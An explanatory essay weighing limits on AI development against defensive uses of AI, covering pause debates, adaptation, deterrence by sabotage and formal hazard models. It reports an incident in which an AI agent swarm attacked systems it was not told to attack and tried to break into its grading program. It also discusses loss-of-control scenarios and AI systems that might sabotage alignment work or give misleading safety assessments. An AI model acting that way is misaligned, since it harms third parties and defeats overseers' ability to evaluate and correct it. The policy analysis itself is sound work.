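# Limiting AI development or using AI for defence: which does more for security?

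## What the two approaches are and what "works better" means

People who want to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) can take two broad approaches. Development limits stop or slow the creation of more capable AI. For example, a government can cap the computing power used to build a system, require a licence, declare a pause or control the sale of specialised chips. Defensive use of AI means deploying AI to prevent, detect or repair harm, including harm from other AI. Many people support some of each, but the two compete for money, skilled staff and political attention. They can also conflict, because a rule that keeps AI from becoming more capable limits defenders' tools too.

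### How companies make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. "General-purpose" means that the same model can draft a letter, fix a computer program and answer a chemistry question. A model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers called parameters. During training, thousands of chips process huge amounts of text and other data for weeks or months, adjusting the parameters until the model predicts the data well. In post-training, developers then refine the model for particular tasks and train it to follow instructions but refuse certain ones. When the company runs the model afterwards, the parameters stay fixed and chips use them to calculate an answer to whatever a user types.

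Compute is the processing that chips do to train or run a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb is that the main training run takes six operations per parameter for each token of training data (a word or piece of a word). A model with 100 billion parameters that learns from 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Running the trained model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, or 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, which is thirty trillion times less than the whole training run. A handful of machines can run a copy of a model that took a data centre to train.

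Compute is the easiest of a developer's inputs to limit. Ideas spread through papers and people, and data is easy to copy, but chips are physical objects, few factories can make the best ones, and a large cluster of them uses a noticeable amount of electricity. Most proposals therefore rely on a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. The threshold does not capture everything that improves a model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in an international review of the science of AI safety, report that bigger training runs still help, but that improvements come increasingly from post-training and from letting a model use more compute while it answers.

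### What defensive use covers

In cyber defence, AI searches software for flaws and drafts fixes, ideally before an attacker finds the same flaws. In biological defence, it can detect signs of an outbreak in sewage samples or hospital data and speed up vaccine design. In monitoring, one AI system checks the work of another and, when something looks wrong, stops that system or alerts a person.

Verification, which means checking that a party to a rule or agreement is keeping it, belongs to both approaches. AI could help inspectors go through satellite images or data centre records, often to check compliance with a limit on AI development. Human inspectors will do much of this work too, so only part of any gain in verification will come from AI.

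### One attack, from training to damage

Suppose a company trains a new model that, among other things, becomes good at finding exploitable flaws in software. The company's testers notice, but the company releases the model anyway, with safeguards. A criminal group gets hold of the model and uses it to find a flaw in a program that hospitals use for patient records. The group breaks in, encrypts the records and demands a ransom. Operations stop for a week.

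A compute cap prevents a company from training a model, or delays the training. A licensing rule applies later, between testing and release. Chip controls also apply early, but only affect developers who cannot get chips elsewhere.

Defensive use has several later chances to stop the attack or limit its harm. The company can have a second AI system watch what customers ask for and cut off the criminals. This works only while the model stays on the company's own servers. With an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, the group can run its own copy without the second system. The makers of the hospital program may have used the same model to find and repair the flaw first, but the repair protects only hospitals that have installed it. Software on the hospital network may also spot the intrusion. If all of these fail, good backups shorten the stoppage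 from a week to an afternoon. The literature calls this capacity to resist, absorb and recover from harm societal resilience.

An early limit therefore prevents every harm the model would have led to, known or unknown, but also removes every benefit. Defence keeps the benefits but has to succeed separately in each hospital. How hard that is depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how much a defender must spend to offset a given amount of spending by an attacker. It also depends on the adaptation buffer, which is the time between a capability first appearing at the frontier and becoming widely available.

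### Misuse, loss of control and conflict between states

The hospital attack is an example of misuse, which is harm done by people using an AI system. Loss of control is harm done by AI systems that act against their operators' intentions and that nobody can correct in time. States may also come into conflict over AI or use it as a weapon against each other. Discussions of AI risk easily mix up these dangers, which is a problem because a measure that reduces misuse may do nothing about loss of control and may make war more likely.

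An incident in 2026 provided a concrete example of loss of control. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described it that September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). According to the essay, a swarm of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) belonging to the rival company OpenAI attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack and tried to break into the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with the same inclinations might take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That is a disputable extrapolation from one incident, but no criminal was involved in the incident, so screening customers would not have prevented it.

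Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse a system depends on its safeguards and how its developers test them, while whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully the developers trained it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something seems wrong.

The usual classifications of AI risk have no clear place for conflict between states. Bengio and colleagues sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic risks such as effects on jobs, with no separate chapter on war. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, considers armed forces the most likely to cause an AI catastrophe. In *d/acc* (2025) he adds that any safety law a government passes will by default exempt its own military. Limits on AI development can also cause conflict. A country that wants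 everyone to stop must find a way to stop those that continue, and Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a blog essay on the pause debate of 2023, mentions Israel's covert action against Iran's nuclear programme as an example of what might follow. Between great powers, such sabotage could escalate into a wider war.

### From one idea to two camps

The two approaches began as a single idea. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that even if nobody can stop a useful technology permanently, people can influence how fast technologies arrive and in what order. He called for "differential technological development", which meant holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. *Differential technology development* (2022), by Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, turned this into a more general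 approach to policy. Its model is clean energy, where it matters a great deal whether low-emission technology comes early or late. The paper proposes delaying or halting technologies that raise risk, and advancing those that defend against a danger, make the dangerous technology itself safer, or offer a substitute for it.

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, asking AI companies to pause for six months. Thousands of people signed it. A few months later, according to Astral Codex Ten, the organisers of a debate on pausing could not find one participant to defend the request as it stood. Companies would probably need more than six months to prepare their next large training run anyway. Chips would keep improving during the pause, so developers could leap ahead when it ended, a problem known as compute overhang.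 The companies most willing to comply would also lose ground to the rest.

The participants instead defended several quite different policies. A "surgical" pause would come just before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers have the most advanced systems to study, and would last about as long as the careful developers' lead over their rivals. David Manheim wanted a regulator modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), with a pause until it was ready. Others wanted a total stop, lasting perhaps decades. Nora Belrose opposed all of these and predicted that research would move to countries with less concern for safety. Manheim concluded that the participants disagreed mostly about what would happen and little about values, which suggests that evidence could settle some of their disagreements.

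Buterin named the other half of Bostrom's idea "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, in a November 2023 essay, *My techno-optimism* (2023). The essay was a reply to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen in praise of technology in general (Fortune, 2023). Buterin shared much of Andreessen's enthusiasm but thought that the direction of progress mattered as well as its speed. He proposed building technologies that favour defence over attack, without handing more power to a central authority. His example was Switzerland, whose mountains made it hard to invade and so helped it to stay free and decentralised. The idea found backers. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which interviewed Buterin on its podcast, advertised a programme for defensive start-ups with an option to invest $250,000 in each.

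Defensive acceleration covers more than defensive uses of AI. Buterin's list includes air filters, masks, cheap virus tests, secure phones and cryptography, most of which need no AI. But defensive acceleration excludes a powerful AI defence system controlled by a single government, because that would fail his condition about central power.

A year later he took up the criticism he had found most compelling, that if human-level AI is three years away and AI far beyond it another three, there is no time to build all the good technologies, and someone must also slow the harmful ones. In *d/acc* he granted the point, with reservations. He distrusted rules tied to the cost of training, since the Chinese company DeepSeek had just trained a first-rate model for a reported $6 million, far below the $100 million threshold in a Californian bill. His first choice was legal liability, possibly extending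 to the owners of any equipment that an AI system hijacks, which would give them good reason to secure it. Although he is the best-known advocate of defence, he also wanted the capability to limit development drastically if liability proved too weak. This "soft pause" would cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips would need three signatures a week from major international bodies to keep running.

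In 2026, the companies moved in the opposite direction. Amodei wrote in September that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. Besides the swarm, he cited recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same. He thought a pause in 2023 had "made little sense" because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones, but he called the models of 2026 a "gold mine". He proposed giving outside evaluators an employee's access to each company, then coordinating among companies in democracies, then attempting an agreement with authoritarian states. He wanted to keep advanced chips from China throughout, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* notes.

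Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk endorsed the call but, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, thought research was unlikely to slow and suggested that companies might keep new capabilities from the public, which would limit release but not development. By the end of November Amodei had five principles for legislation. Common Dreams's *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s Not Enough* (2026) reports that they included a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to build its successor. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Two members of Congress, Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders, had a bill to ban superintelligence outright. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz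 (thezvi) wanted Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. The question is fair, because an objection that rests on China disappears if China stops too. Amodei's company was preparing to sell shares to the public, which is a reason to judge his proposals on their content.

### Four tests

To say that one approach works better than another is to compare them on at least four counts.

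The most obvious test of which approach works better is how much it reduces the total risk from all three dangers. A rough measure of this is expected harm, which is the probability of each kind of disaster multiplied by its damage, summed over all kinds. An invented example shows why the sum matters. Suppose a misuse disaster does one unit of damage and a war does three, with yearly chances of 4 and 1 per cent. Expected harm is then 0.04 × 1 + 0.01 × 3 = 0.07. A strict compute cap that halves the chance of misuse, as intended, but doubles the chance of war raises expected harm to 0.02 × 1 + 0.02 × 3 = 0.08.

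How soon a measure takes effect and how long it lasts also matter. A legislature has to pass a law before it can take effect, and a software fix protects nobody until people install it. Compute limits become less effective as chips and training methods improve. In the blog essay's example, a laptop might one day do the work of a supercomputer. Bengio and colleagues describe the resulting "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for proof may leave society exposed.

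Measures differ in how much cooperation they need. A hospital can repair its own computers, and a leading company could use its lead to carry out a surgical pause on its own. Buterin's chip lock needs the cooperation of chip makers, governments and international bodies. The reception of Amodei's plan suggests that such broad cooperation is hard to get. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold China back.

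The fourth test is how much harm each approach does by restricting freedom, concentrating power or forgoing benefits. Regulators can achieve safety by allowing very little. Astral Codex Ten argues that most medicines sold in the United States are safe and fairly effective, but that FDA approval costs so much that few new ones appear each year, and patients die waiting for them. The blog's author guesses that there is a 20 per cent chance that AI destroys the world, but a more than 50 per cent chance that without AI civilisation dies or decays within a century from other causes. These are one man's guesses, but they show how giving up AI's benefits could also mean giving up protection against other dangers. Either approach can also concentrate power, whether through a licence that only the largest companies can afford or through defensive monitoring that becomes surveillance of everyone. When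 Buterin asked his followers whether they would rather see a dangerous technology monopolised or delayed by ten years, they chose delay by a wide margin, whichever monopolist he named.

Few people get to apply these tests to the two approaches as wholes. A legislator with time to push one bill, or a foundation with a few million dollars left, needs to know where the next unit of political effort or money would remove the most expected harm with acceptable drawbacks. The approach that is better overall can still be the worse use of the next dollar if its easy gains are gone. The two approaches can also draw on different resources. A compute cap takes mainly political effort, while repairing old software takes mainly engineers. Each approach also affects the value of the other. A defensive plan that takes a year is worth little if the danger arrives in six months, and delaying AI development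 is worth more if defenders have a plan for using the extra time.

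## The arguments for each approach

Advocates of using AI for defence usually argue from how fast AI capabilities spread, while advocates of limits argue from dangers that would leave no time to respond or nobody left to do so. Both could be right, and several writers have proposed plans in which one approach strengthens the other.

### Why blocking access may fail

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner agrees that AI with strong programming and scientific skills could help people hack power grids or release new diseases, that some people would try, that society is unprepared, and that one success could kill thousands or millions. But she rejects the usual conclusion that governments must keep such models out of most people's hands indefinitely. She was replying to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks (an AI safety researcher),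 Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Wang (the founder of the data company Scale AI). That paper calls its policy nonproliferation, after the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

Toner's argument depends on two cost trends. Training the best model in the world costs more every year, but once somebody has built a model with a particular ability, the cost of building another with the same ability falls quickly because chips and training methods improve. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI trained in 2020 with computing worth an estimated $4.6 million or more. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. By one estimate, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3 by 2024.

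A rule about the frontier has to cover only a few enormous projects, while a rule about a fixed level of capability has to cover more people each year. Toner writes that an AI task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. Preventing misuse calls for the second kind of rule, because a model that can help a novice make smallpox in a garage is no less dangerous when better models exist. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb had kept shrinking. Inspectors could have started with large stocks and enrichment plants, but eventually they would have had to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, since soil contains traces of uranium. Such a regime becomes both more intrusive and less effective.

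Toner proposes treating this interval as an adaptation buffer, during which tests of frontier models show what most attackers cannot do yet but soon will. Governments could use the time to help power and water companies rework their security and to make sure that frontier models' hacking skills go into defensive software first. To prepare for biological threats, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile masks and get ready to make vaccines quickly. Much of this work doesn't require AI. Toner is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity and offers these measures only as a sketch.

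Delaying the release of open-weight models lengthens the buffer by postponing its end, and better forecasting does so by letting defenders start sooner. OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats, and Toner took this to mean that the buffer for that danger had already begun.

Hendrycks and colleagues think that in the worst cases attackers have an advantage that a buffer will not remove. Software in critical infrastructure can go unrepaired for decades because the machines have to keep running, the maker has gone out of business or other equipment depends on the old version. An attacker needs only one hole, so the defender has to close them all. Someone can also release a new pathogen long before anyone develops a cure. They cite the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American project to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles, which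 cost a great deal and never produced a reliable shield. They argue that technologies should spread freely if they favour defence, but not if they favour attack and can do catastrophic damage.

This is a good reason to doubt that a buffer will be enough, but Toner doesn't claim it will. If several new dangers arrive within a few years, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances". An attacker's advantage also doesn't make it more feasible to block a capability permanently. If the capability will reach attackers anyway, a power station with software that can't be repaired should start replacing it now. The advantage does justify greater efforts to delay the capability, and Toner supports limited delays. She and her opponents differ mainly over how long a delay can last and how much intrusion it would require.

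### Living with a capability that has spread

Bernardi and colleagues offer a more systematic way to plan such preparations. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of availability. Planners therefore treat what AI can do and who has it as fixed, and look for other ways to reduce the harm. They compare adaptation to preparing for a warmer climate, as distinct from cutting emissions.

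"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" divides the path to harm into five steps. Someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Development limits and release rules act on the first two steps. Adaptation acts on the other three, by avoiding dangerous uses, defending against them, or remedying the damage.

One of the paper's examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure, such as an electricity grid. Avoidance makes the attack harder to attempt or less attractive. Governments can agree to track and prosecute such groups together, and better monitoring can catch intruders early. Defence limits the damage if the attack goes ahead. AI tools find and repair flaws in the grid's software, and companies warn one another, so that the attack fails or shuts down only a small area. Remedy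 helps people recover if the power goes out anyway. Hospitals switch to backup generators, engineers restart the grid using a rehearsed plan, and a compensation scheme spreads the cost.

The effects of these layers multiply. If avoidance prevents half of all attempts, defence defeats half of the rest, and remedy halves the damage from those that succeed, then ½ × ½ × ½, or one eighth, of the original expected harm remains, although each layer alone would only halve it. But if the damage is permanent, remedy contributes nothing and a quarter remains.

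AI is only part of the defence in this example, so the case for adaptation is broader than the case for defensive use of AI. Nouri (2025) makes the narrower case in *To defend against malicious AI*. He wants the United States to add a "third pillar" to chip export controls and developers' safeguards, made up of AI models that learn what normal activity looks like on a power grid or in a DNA laboratory and flag or stop anything unusual. He doubts that denying chips to rivals is enough, since the Chinese company Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting many of them. Banks already use similar models against card fraud, but a grid operator has seen few serious attacks, while banks have huge numbers of frauds to learn from. A false alarm that cuts the power also does more harm than a false alarm at a bank.

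The main objection to adaptation is that societies are slow to adapt. AI may create problems faster than institutions can respond, and some of the damage may be irreversible. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that serious measures against smoking came decades after its dangers were widely understood. They recommend building the capacity to adapt before it is needed, so that governments and companies routinely identify risks, choose responses and measure the results. They also recommend that companies release powerful models in stages to give everyone else more time to adapt. Although they are among the main advocates of adaptation, they want it to complement controls on AI, not replace them.

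### Harms that allow no second attempt

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues for limits in the tenth essay of his series on the alignment problem. Working out how to align each new generation of AI, which means getting it to act as people intend, takes time. If developers build a generation that can overpower people before they have done that work, humanity may die out or permanently lose control of its future. So in some realistic situations, survival depends on being able to slow down. Anyone who accepts this but rules out slowing down has in effect decided that "our plan is to die" in those situations.

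Having their own AI may not protect defenders if loss of control begins inside the company that builds the system. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a company that has an AI able to do first-rate research at a hundred times human speed and sets 10,000 copies to work on better AI. Even if overall progress becomes only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. The result could be superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, before the company has sold or published anything. Toner says her argument does not cover loss of control, and her buffer gives no protection here because the danger is already present at the frontier. The swarm of agents described earlier attacked outside systems while OpenAI was still grading them.

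Some defences can also work inside a company, such as other AI systems that watch the researchers. But a hospital's backups and a city's stock of masks cannot help there. Only the company, or someone with authority over it, can stop the work in time.

Even a perfectly managed pause would do some harm, because people would die of diseases that a safe superintelligence might have cured, and a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic might come first. Carlsmith estimates this harm from two rates. About 0.75 per cent of the world's people die each year, and he puts the risk of a civilisation-ending disaster from causes other than AI at about 0.1 per cent a year. Delay is worthwhile, roughly, as long as each extra year reduces the chance of an AI catastrophe by more than the relevant rate. If a year of research lowers that chance from 20 to 18 per cent, the two-point reduction exceeds both rates.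 If, years later, another year would lower it by only 0.05 points, the reduction is smaller than either rate and further delay is not worthwhile.

So how fast research reduces the risk matters more than how large the risk is. Carlsmith reports that Bostrom, considering only people alive today, favours at most a few years of delay. Carlsmith gives future generations more weight and so accepts a longer delay. But he criticises advocates of a pause who would demand something close to proof of safety before lifting it.

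### Whether anyone would hold back

Many critics of limits accept all this but reply that rivals will never stop. They often picture the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Carlsmith thinks it may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate as long as the other does.

In his example, a country believes the chance of extinction is 50 per cent if it builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. Suppose the country values extinction at 0, survival in a world it leads at 1, survival in a world its rival leads at *v*, and survival in a shared world at halfway between the last two, (1 + *v*)/2. If the rival rushes, holding back is worth 0.4*v* and winning the race is worth 0.5, so the country rushes too. If the rival holds back, rushing is worth 0.5 and holding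 back is worth 0.9 × (1 + *v*)/2, which is more whenever *v* is above about 0.11. The country would therefore hold back if its rival did, unless it thought life under that rival was little better than extinction.

Some governments may prefer risking catastrophe to losing to a rival. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", and a leader who does not believe in the danger will rush anyway. They reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid, and because without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Carlsmith replies that political will could change sharply as the dangers become more visible. The supply of advanced chips also depends on a few firms, such as ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan, so governments could limit AI development by controlling that supply.

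Better algorithms are harder to control. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's compute needs 3.3 halvings, or a little over two years, to catch up with a leader that has stopped. With a hundredth, it needs 6.6 halvings, or about four and a half years. A pause would probably slow research on algorithms too, though AI researchers could speed it up. Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could probably hold dangerous development back for a few years, but doubts it could do so for decades. Stopping secret research everywhere would take surveillance that he finds frightening in itself.

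He also sees a problem with letting safe projects continue during a pause. A national regulator can examine a company's evidence of safety and keep its secrets, much as aviation authorities certify aircraft but don't build them. An international body would have inspectors from rival states. They might need to see how an American system works to judge it, and Americans would assume that the Chinese government would learn the methods. Leaked methods would also help secret projects and so shorten the pause. Banning all projects would avoid this problem but give up much of the safety research that the pause was meant to allow.

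### How restraint can backfire

The best-known way a pause can do harm is through the compute overhang described earlier, in which developers leap ahead when the pause ends and people lose the chance to learn from the smaller steps along the way. Ideas, like computing power, can accumulate during a pause if researchers keep working on paper or on small machines.

*Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* looks for similar jumps elsewhere and finds none. This weakens the objection but doesn't refute it, because governments have rarely banned progress in a technology while its main input kept improving. A jump would also be smaller if governments restricted chip production as well or raised a compute cap gradually, because less unused compute would accumulate. Carlsmith prefers rules that apply anew at each level of capability to a single pause that ends all at once.

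He worries more that an authority strong enough to restrain the United States and China could abuse its power, especially if it also ran the world's only advanced AI project. Democracies might also restrain themselves while authoritarian states catch up. Some forms of restraint don't have these drawbacks. A company that leaves the race, for example, gives nobody else new powers, but its rivals go on without it. Badly designed rules could also cause a backlash that makes better ones harder to pass.

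In *The Adolescence of Technology*, written before he called for pacing the frontier, Amodei concluded that rules should be as simple and light as possible. He thought much stronger action might well become necessary, but wanted to wait for stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger, partly because nobody can write a good rule against a vague danger. By the time that evidence arrives, however, governments may be unable to restrain AI even if they want to. *The Closing Window* (2026) names three developments that could put them in this position: the spread of hardware, better algorithms, and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. A government can address both concerns by doing what Carlsmith calls "building the brakes", which means preparing now to impose limits, for instance by tracking chips, and deciding later whether to impose them.

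### Using AI to make AI safe

*Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, a 2025 talk by Carlsmith at Anthropic, describes two feedback loops. The capability loop is recursive self-improvement, which accelerates progress. In the safety loop, better AI does more and more of the safety work, such as alignment research, testing, and helping governments coordinate. Carlsmith compares a developer's "capability frontier", the most powerful system it has built, with its "safety range", the most powerful system it knows how to make safe. The frontier must never pass the safety range. A developer can extend the range or hold back the frontier, so the argument supports both using AI for defence and limiting its development.

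Human researchers are few and slow. If they alone do the safety work while thousands of AI systems improve capabilities, they will almost certainly fall behind unless the problem turns out to be easy. The plan therefore depends on a period when AI systems can do much of the safety work but cannot yet overpower people, which Carlsmith calls the "sweet spot". *Can we safely automate alignment research* gives a reason to expect something like it. An AI able to escape control could probably also do alignment research as well as the best human experts, and would eventually need to in order to control its own successors. So developers would probably have systems capable of such research for at least a while before any could escape control, though that period could last two years or two weeks.

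In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute warn that AI systems doing alignment research could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments, even if they are not trying to deceive anyone. Much of this research consists of "fuzzy" tasks that people find hard to supervise. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for the institute's alignment team, adds that some answers are unsafe to check. A developer can run a new model to see whether it writes better programs, but nobody can safely test a superintelligence by giving it a chance to seize power.

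Carlsmith would begin with research that experiments can check, where human scientists have a good record of judging results. Large numbers of AI systems could then research better ways to judge arguments that experiments cannot settle, and to catch systems that sabotage their work. He thinks this has a real chance of succeeding but could fail if developers give it too little time or computing power. A developer under pressure will want to use the same AI systems to get ahead, and a limit on capability work would make it easier to assign them to safety research.

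In Keep the Future Human, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes another way to combine limits with use. He would forbid systems that are general, autonomous and highly capable all at once, and rely on "tool AI" that doesn't have all three properties. He expects such tools to provide almost everything people want from AI without weakening national security. Carlsmith suspects that people would have to give up more than Aguirre hopes. The limits would cause difficulty in cyber defence, because an agent needs a good deal of autonomy to respond to an intrusion without waiting for a person.

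### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang combine three policies. They would deter rival states from dangerous AI projects, keep chips and dangerous models from terrorists, and make their own countries more competitive, chiefly by building chip factories at home and adopting AI in the armed forces. The most original policy is deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

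On this argument, a state that sees a rival racing towards superintelligence has reason to sabotage the project, because its survival is threatened whether or not the rival keeps control of its AI. Losing control would endanger everyone, and keeping it may allow the rival to dominate everyone else. Sabotage is also much easier than protection. Spies can read a company's messages, hackers can quietly spoil a training run or attack a data centre's cooling, and missiles can destroy the building. Building the data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long, and rivals could attack during construction. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that states which understand this will not bid for dominance, and want rivals to make their threats clear, put data centres far from cities, and accept inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site is following the rules.

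Carlsmith considers MAIM dangerously unstable, partly because it fails if a country learns to protect its AI projects. MAIM therefore conflicts directly with using AI for defence. Once AI makes data centres hard to hack, rivals can mostly threaten only physical attacks, which are much more likely to start a war. Hendrycks and colleagues propose an understanding not to fortify data centres, modelled on the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. But they also want companies to protect their models against theft by terrorists. A data centre would then have to keep terrorists out while remaining vulnerable to a rival's intelligence service, which would be difficult to engineer and even harder to justify to the data centre's owner.

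Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that adversaries who expect powerful AI to give the United States a decisive advantage may take extreme preventive action, even if it never provides one. They suggest that the United States could make itself safer by demonstrating that it would not use AI to threaten other nations' survival. That would be hard to demonstrate while openly racing for military superiority.

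Toner's objection also applies to the nonproliferation policy, but only in part. She thinks chip export controls are useless for stopping someone with eight chips in a basement, but more realistic for limiting who can build a cluster of hundreds of thousands. *Superintelligence Strategy* therefore makes a better case for slowing rival states than for keeping dangerous models from terrorists. A combined plan can also work against itself. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes a tension between controlling AI and distributing it, where a measure that makes one disaster less likely can make another more likely.

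### The facts in dispute

Toner's argument depends on how quickly the cost of a given capability falls, and on whether defenders can finish their work before attackers get it. If attackers usually get a capability years after it first appears, and hospitals install software fixes within weeks, preparation can achieve most of what she hopes. Even a short delay in development is valuable if attackers get the capability within months and fixes take years. AI might also help defenders more in software but attackers more in biology, in which case each field needs its own policy.

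The case for limits depends on whether loss of control is a realistic danger, whether it would come with warning, and how much each year of delay would reduce the risk. It also depends on whether states can detect large training runs, how soon better algorithms would make small runs dangerous, and whether ending a pause would cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities. If states cannot check one another at all, an international pause could leave the most careful countries behind.

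Carlsmith's plan needs AI systems to do trustworthy alignment research well before they can escape control, and people to be able to tell good research from research that only looks good. MAIM needs states to notice a dangerous project in time, to disable it without starting a war, and to remain unable to protect their own projects.

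## Formal models of slowing development and investing in safety

Carlsmith's test for when to end a pause is a small mathematical model that compares how fast research lowers the risk with how fast people die while they wait. Economists and philosophers have built larger ones. These models show what follows from an assumption and which assumptions change the answer. They cannot be used to estimate how dangerous AI is, because the modeller has to assume a level of danger at the start.

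### State hazard and step hazard

Most of the models describe danger with a hazard rate, which is the chance per month (or year) of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Adding up the hazard over time gives the cumulative hazard *H*, which reaches 0.12 after a year at 0.01 a month. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), here about 11 per cent. A 75 per cent probability corresponds to an *H* of about 1.39. When *H* is this large, halving it cuts the probability by only a third, to 50 per cent.

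Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguished two kinds of hazard. State hazard grows the longer the world stays in a vulnerable condition. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives the example of an asteroid strike, which is more likely over a longer period. Step hazard comes with each advance, such as switching on the first superintelligence, however long the world took to get there. Some writers call this second kind transition risk.

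Suppose that running today's AI systems carries a state hazard of 0.01 a month, and that moving to the next generation carries a step hazard of 0.1. If developers take a year to make the move, *H* is 0.12 + 0.1 = 0.22, a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. If they take two years, *H* is 0.24 + 0.1 = 0.34, or 29 per cent. The delay raises the risk because nobody used the extra time to reduce the hazards. Now suppose that safety research in the first of the two years halves every later hazard. *H* is then 0.12 + 0.06 + 0.05 = 0.23, about the same as with the one-year move. The research has to remove more than half of the later hazard for the delay to reduce the risk.

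### Gan's model of a regulated developer

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan models this trade-off for a regulated developer. His model covers the period between the first AI that fully automates software engineering and an AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. He takes his main numbers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that estimated this period would last 18 months at full speed, with a 75 per cent chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI.

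The developer's compute doubles every six months. At full speed, 45 per cent of it serves customers, 50 per cent goes to capability research and 5 per cent to safety research. The speed of capability research grows with the square root of its compute, so four times the compute doubles the speed. Better models also do research faster, up to ten times faster by the end. Progress is therefore slow for a year and then very quick. The developer covers the upper half of the capability range, where Gan puts three quarters of the danger, in the last three months.

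Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, which reduces both kinds of hazard:

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−*S*)

Each 0.69 added to *S* halves the hazard from the current model and from every later one. At the productivity Gan uses, a month of research with the usual 5 per cent of compute removes 8.3 per cent of all later hazard, and a year removes about 64 per cent. Adding compute has diminishing returns. If the developer puts all its compute into safety research, it uses twenty times as much as usual but learns only 2.7 times as fast.

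The regulator promises to keep the hazard at or below 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 per cent for each of three leading companies. It also promises that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed. The 12-month limit represents competition from a rival, which the AI Futures Project estimates would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

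Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling, so research must halve the hazard about 5.8 times. With all compute devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the developer needs at least 17.2 months. It has 30 months, made up of 18 months of full-speed development and the 12 that the deadline allows. If safety research were half as productive, the same work would take more than 34 months, and the regulator would have to break one of its promises. If productivity were below 0.57 of the assumed level (17.2 ÷ 30), the regulator could not keep both promises under any rule, whatever the order of the research.

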